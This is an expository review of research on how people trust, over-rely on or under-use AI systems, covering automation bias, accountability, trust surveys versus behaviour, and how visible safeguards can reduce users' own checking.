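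The same habit can put people off a useful system. Dreyfuss and Raux showed about 900 parents and expectant parents real mistakes by Dewey, a parenting-advice chatbot. A chatbot asked which car seat to buy might instead explain where to install one, or recommend a brand of baby food. Neither answer helps, but a person who gave the second would seem much less competent. After seeing the more humanly reasonable kind of mistake, 49 per cent of participants chose a link to Dewey over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39 per cent after seeing the less reasonable kind. Other parents had rated the two kinds as equally useless, and most of Dewey's answers were good. The absurd mistakes may even be safer, because a parent can spot them at once.

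*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, a more recent experiment by Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), did not find the same pattern in what people were willing to pay. They showed 577 American adults an AI tool drawing ten diagrams, with one, three or five errors in either the simplest diagrams or the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool and earn 50 cents if it drew a new diagram correctly.

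The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. It was 23 cents after errors in simple diagrams and 25 after errors in complex ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But in a questionnaire, people's opinion of AI's usefulness fell slightly further after errors in simple diagrams. The diagrams were in order of difficulty, so participants could probably see the pattern of errors easily, and perhaps people mind strange errors, such as those in simple diagrams, less once they know where they occur.

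The bids also depended only weakly on the number of errors. If the tool had worked as well for the bidders as in the demonstration, the chance to use it would have been worth 45 cents after a demonstration with one error and 25 cents after one with five. Bidders had to write their own instructions for the tool, which may explain some of their caution after a nearly perfect demonstration.

### Why people stop checking

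Once an automated system has proved useful, people may pay too little attention to its mistakes. Skitka's NASA report *Automation* describes an experiment in which 80 students did a simulated flying task. Half had an automated aid that announced events such as a gauge entering the red zone. Skitka told them that the aid could make mistakes but the gauges were always right.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without one missed 0.18. On six other occasions, the aid's recommendation contradicted the instruments, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times. Even so, students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events overall, compared with 84 for the others.

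Training and experience only partly protect people from following wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40. The table shows how often radiologists rated a mammogram correctly.

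| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists had some reason to trust the system, because its first ten suggestions were correct. A system that made errors at random on 30 per cent of mammograms would have had only about a 3 per cent chance of getting the first ten right. But the researchers had deliberately made those suggestions correct, so they were no guide to the next 40. The radiologists could check each suggestion against the mammogram, yet when the system was wrong, most of the less experienced radiologists' ratings were wrong too, either because they followed the system or for some other reason.

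*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which a language model's mistakes biased physicians' diagnoses.

### Does accountability make people check?

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether people rely less blindly on an automated aid if they have to answer for their work. Students who were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer events and followed fewer bad recommendations than the other students. This fits Lerner and Tetlock's conclusion that accountability reduces errors caused by inattention.

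Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, however, found that making professional pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance in simulated flights where the automation sometimes failed. Airline pilots already have to answer for their flying, so an experimenter's demand may have added little. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but this may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable.

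Accountability may help most when the automation is poor. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students tried to identify targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Students with the worse aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those held accountable.

In *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, Wilkins (2019) found only two published experiments on accountability and automation, and an authority figure was present in both. In Wilkins's own experiment with 40 people, those who expected an interview afterwards shared resources differently with an automated partner, even with no authority figure in the room. The experiment didn't test whether they would notice the partner's mistakes.

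Telling people that they are responsible for checking an AI system's output may not be enough to make them check it more thoroughly. *Check the box!* describes an experiment in which participants used an AI-based system to select job applicants. Those who had read about the system's errors checked its recommendations more thoroughly, but those who had read about their own responsibility did not. The study distinguishes accountability from responsibility, which is only the duty to do a task. A notice telling users that they are responsible for checking a chatbot's answers doesn't make them accountable. Even lawyers, who are both responsible and accountable, sometimes file citations that they haven't checked.

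People over-rely on AI partly because checking its answers takes time. If one answer in 20 is wrong and each takes five minutes to check, a user finds, on average, one error per 100 minutes of checking. She may reasonably decide not to bother unless missing an error would be worse than losing that time. Accountability can make missing an error worse for her, but a developer can also make errors easier to find. According to *Is That Clear?* (2026), making checking more worthwhile can reduce over-reliance on AI.

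*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether sources and explanations help people rely on a language model's answers when they are right and not when they are wrong. In the study, 308 people saw difficult factual questions with answers from a model, some of them wrong. When the model cited sources, people relied less on its wrong answers and more on its right ones. When it explained its answers, they relied more on both right and wrong answers. Explanations helped people resist wrong answers only if the explanations contained inconsistencies.

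### When others can see that you used AI

People may also rely on AI too little because they worry about how it looks. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 American freelancers to categorise images with help from AI recommendations. An evaluator would help decide which of them got a second job at double the pay. The evaluator saw how accurate each worker was and, for some workers, also how often they had changed an answer to match the AI's.

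Workers whose use of AI was visible switched to the AI's answer 26.2 per cent of the time, compared with 30.5 per cent for the others. Their accuracy fell from 79.1 to 76.4 per cent. They didn't become better at choosing which recommendations to follow, although they spent slightly longer on their first answers. All of them knew that the evaluator had been told to judge only how accurate they would be if they repeated the same AI-assisted job.

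Their worry seems to have been justified. Almog later had returning workers rate one another, and paid them according to the accuracy of the worker they ended up with. The raters penalised a worker slightly more for following three extra AI recommendations than for giving one wrong answer. In Almog's companion experiment, *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), being observed reduced AI use and accuracy even when the observer's opinion had no effect on pay.

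The AI in these experiments recognised images, and people may feel differently about being seen to use a language model. Both groups of freelancers were accountable for their accuracy, so the results don't show that accountability itself does harm. But they suggest that a hospital that wants accurate diagnoses should be careful about showing managers how often each radiologist agrees with the AI, because radiologists who expect to look lazy for agreeing with it may override good advice.

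### Trust in experts who use AI

Patients and clients often depend on AI indirectly, through a professional who uses it. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) had 157 people plan a course schedule with a simulated university advisor. Some advisors worked alone, some asked an AI assistant to check their work, and some had an AI assistant that monitored them automatically. In half of the conditions the advisor made a mistake, but every participant ended up with a valid schedule.

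Participants trusted advisors less after a mistake and were less willing to use them again. They did not trust the AI more for correcting the mistake. Whether and how an AI was involved did not significantly affect trust in the advisor or how much a mistake reduced that trust.

A medical follow-up by Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) had 166 people watch a technician perform an ultrasound scan for a blood clot. The researchers also combined the results with those of the advising study, for 323 participants in total. Mistakes again reduced trust in the human expert, on all eight measures the studies shared. Mistakes had no significant effect on trust in the expert and AI as a team, and their effect didn't differ significantly between medicine and advising.

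These null results are weak evidence that there is no effect. Each study split its participants into six groups averaging fewer than 30 people, so it could have missed a moderate difference. Participants also judged a single imaginary case, with nothing at stake for their grades or health.

It is sensible to trust an advisor less after a mistake, since the next one might happen when no AI is there to catch it. But a student who wants to know whether the advising office will get her schedule right should judge the advisor and the AI assistant together. Similarly, a clinic's good record may have depended on its AI system, so a patient can't be sure the record will hold if the clinic stops using it.

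### What people say about trust

In surveys, people report trusting AI more for some tasks than for others. In *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, Bouyzourn and Birch (2025) surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh, who trusted ChatGPT most for coding and summarising and least for entertainment and producing citations. One student had begun to trust it for finding information, then looked up its references and found they didn't exist.

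Trust also varied by student. On a scale from 1 to 5, frequent users rated their trust in ChatGPT at 3.43 on average, and infrequent users at 2.85. Students who said they understood how language models work gave it 3.06, compared with 3.35 for the rest. These groups may have used ChatGPT for different things, but they rated the same product, so their ratings can't all directly measure its reliability. Frequent use might build trust, or people who trust it might use it more.

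In *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China*, Lai, Ran and colleagues (2026) developed a ten-question trust scale and tested it on 934 people. People who knew more about AI scored higher, almost the opposite of the Edinburgh result, though the two studies measured knowledge differently. The scale measures how capable, responsive and transparent people think AI is. In interviews with 68 students and teachers at a high school, people also mentioned the stakes of a task and whether institutions would answer for problems, which the scale doesn't measure. Someone could therefore score high and still refuse to use a chatbot for a medical decision.

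A large international survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG in 2025 found that more people regularly used AI than were willing to trust it. Most respondents also said that safeguards such as human oversight and independent checks would make them more willing to trust AI. This shows that people want such safeguards, but the question was hypothetical, and people often predict their own use of AI badly.

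### What people do

Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, compared predictions with behaviour in three studies of 2,691 people. One group read descriptions of simple tasks and said whether they would prefer to do them alone or with AI. Another did the tasks with a chatbot available. The first group chose AI for 33 per cent of tasks, while the second used it for 47 per cent. For the easiest tasks the figures were 20 and 38 per cent, and some people used the chatbot to add 27 and 56.

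People also expected AI to save them 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved only 7.5. On the easiest tasks it made them about 10 seconds slower, mainly because they had to write a prompt and read the answer. Experience didn't correct the mistake. Participants who had to use AI for their first two tasks chose it for 44.5 per cent of the later ones, compared with 27.7 per cent for those who had started without it, and they were more convinced that it was faster.

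These results show that a survey of intentions can badly underestimate how much people will use AI. They don't show that people trusted AI more than they admitted. People may have used it out of curiosity or to avoid thinking, and a wrong answer would have had little consequence for them.

People can also say they trust a system less than it deserves and still rely on it too much. The students in Skitka's study thought that their aid announced about 81 per cent of events, when it announced 94 per cent, yet they missed many of the events it failed to announce. A company that saw only their opinions might have tried to increase their trust, when they needed help to keep watching the gauges.

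### Safeguards that people can see

Some safeguards justify the trust they create. In Erlei's market experiment, for example, people bought more readily from AI sellers when liability rules guaranteed that their problem would be solved.

But people may react to seeing a safeguard without knowing how well it works. In Kim and colleagues' medical study, participants thought the technician was more expert when an AI system monitored the scan automatically than when the technician worked alone or asked the AI for help. The monitoring might well have made the scan safer, but it didn't make the technician more skilled.

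Visible oversight can increase the number of errors that get through. Suppose a chatbot gives ten wrong answers in every 100, and users check half of its answers and catch every error they check. Five errors get through. The company then announces that human reviewers oversee the system, and users start to check only a tenth of the answers. If the reviewers catch two of the ten errors, eight reach the users, who catch 0.8 of them on average. About seven errors now get through, although the company has added a real safeguard and users probably trust the chatbot more. The reviewers would need to catch about 44 per cent of the errors to make up for the users' reduced checking.

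This announcement would look like a success in a trust survey. To find out whether it was, the company could plant known errors in a trial with ordinary users and count how many get past both the reviewers and the users, with and without the announcement. It could also tell users which kinds of error the reviewers usually miss, so they know what still needs checking.
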